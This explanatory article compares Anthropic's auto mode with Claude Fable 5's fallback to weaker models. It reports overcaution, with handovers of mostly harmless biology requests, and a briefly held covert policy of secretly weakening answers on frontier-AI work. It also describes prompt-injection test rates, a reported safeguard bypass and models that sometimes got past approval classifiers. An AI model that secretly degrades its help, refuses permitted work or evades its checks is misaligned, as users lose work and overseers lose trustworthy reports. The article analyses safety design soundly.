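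OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 scenarios in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Each scenario ran ten times per model. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. With Auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access.

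These figures depend on the models as much as on the switches. With permission checks off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had a larger effect in this test, preventing about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test used versions from July, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

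### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Fable 5's rule is closer to the original Simplex design because it hands the work to a second model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations.

At launch, separate classifiers looked for requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means extracting a model's abilities in order to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice.

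Anthropic trusts Opus 4.8 with these requests because it is less able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the second reason given earlier for trusting a fallback. Nobody has proved that it is safe. Like other fallbacks, it has to be weak only in the areas where it takes over.

Opus 4.8 is also useful as a fallback, which affects where the threshold should be. In the threshold formula N/(N + M), M is the loss from a missed handover and N is the loss from a needless one. Suppose M is 10,000, and N is 10 if the handover ends in a refusal but only 1 if Opus 4.8 answers. Using the weaker model instead of refusing then lowers the threshold from about one in a thousand to about one in ten thousand, so a good fallback justifies handing over at a lower level of risk.

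Anthropic set the switch cautiously. It reported that handovers happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the requests were harmless. Most of them probably were, because serious misuse is rare. If 4% of sessions included a handover and one session in a thousand involved real misuse, at least 97.5% of the affected sessions would involve no misuse. The average also greatly understates the burden on people in the covered fields. The first version of the rule sent nearly all biology questions to the weaker model.

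### The hidden restriction

Fable 5's safeguards worked differently in a fourth area, requests to help develop frontier language models (the most advanced ones), for example by building the systems that train them. Willison (2026) preserved the wording from the original system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, and would not tell the user.

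Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for covering the area. The company feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It also wanted to enforce its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, against those most willing to break them.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the hidden safeguard caused an immediate backlash. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to tools needed for work without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the safeguard strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while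 hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Flagged requests about frontier development would now go to Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this the wrong tradeoff and apologised. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

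The original reasoning has some logic, because a person trying to get past a safeguard learns something from every visible handover, just as an attacker can estimate a secret switching threshold by watching a car brake. But the secrecy also deliberately created mode confusion. A researcher who received a weakened answer would think it was the best the model could do, and might abandon a good idea because of it. Someone flagged by mistake would have no reason to complain, so the company would hear about fewer of its errors. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the remaining answers came with no sign that they were unaffected.

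The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred dropping the whole category. By contrast, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others develop frontier models, and that its serious mistake was hiding the safeguard.

### Fewer needless handovers

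On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July.

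Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, an attacker could have gotten the same results from the fallback without the bypass. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

Needless handovers of this kind are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request must look clearly safe to get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin limits the harm from small failures, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless. Similarly, a car that brakes a few metres early can tolerate a small error in its distance sensor.

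The company has since narrowed the margin in some areas. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms or laboratory results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to Claude Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the biology fallback. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them.

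A fallback model can have its own fallback. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 passes requests flagged as cybersecurity risks to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes.

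### Different suspects

The two rules differ in most of the powers that make up authority:

| | Auto mode | Fable 5's fallback |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A risky action that the user hasn't authorised | A request or answer in a covered area |
| What happens next | The agent tries another way, and a person takes over after repeated blocks | A weaker Claude model answers |
| Why the fallback is trusted | Refusing usually changes nothing, and the user knows what they wanted | The weaker model can give less help with serious harm |
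| Who can overrule it | The user, except for hard rules | Nobody during the conversation, though vetted users can get Mythos |
| Whether the user knows | Yes | Yes, since the reversal in June |

Most of these differences arise because the two rules guard against different parties. Auto mode protects the user from the agent, so the user's consent can make a blocked action acceptable. Fable 5's rule protects other people from the user, so the user's assurance that a request is harmless isn't enough. Somebody planning an attack would give the same assurance. Anthropic therefore checks users' identities in advance through the verification programmes.

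Fable 5's rule offers little protection against a model with harmful plans of its own. Its classifiers check for dangerous subjects, and a model could delete a company's backups during a task that has nothing to do with biology or hacking. Auto mode is better able to stop this because it checks the action, whatever the motive. But Anthropic tuned it mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and in the company's own tests, the 5.1 models could still sometimes get past approvals and auto mode's classifiers.
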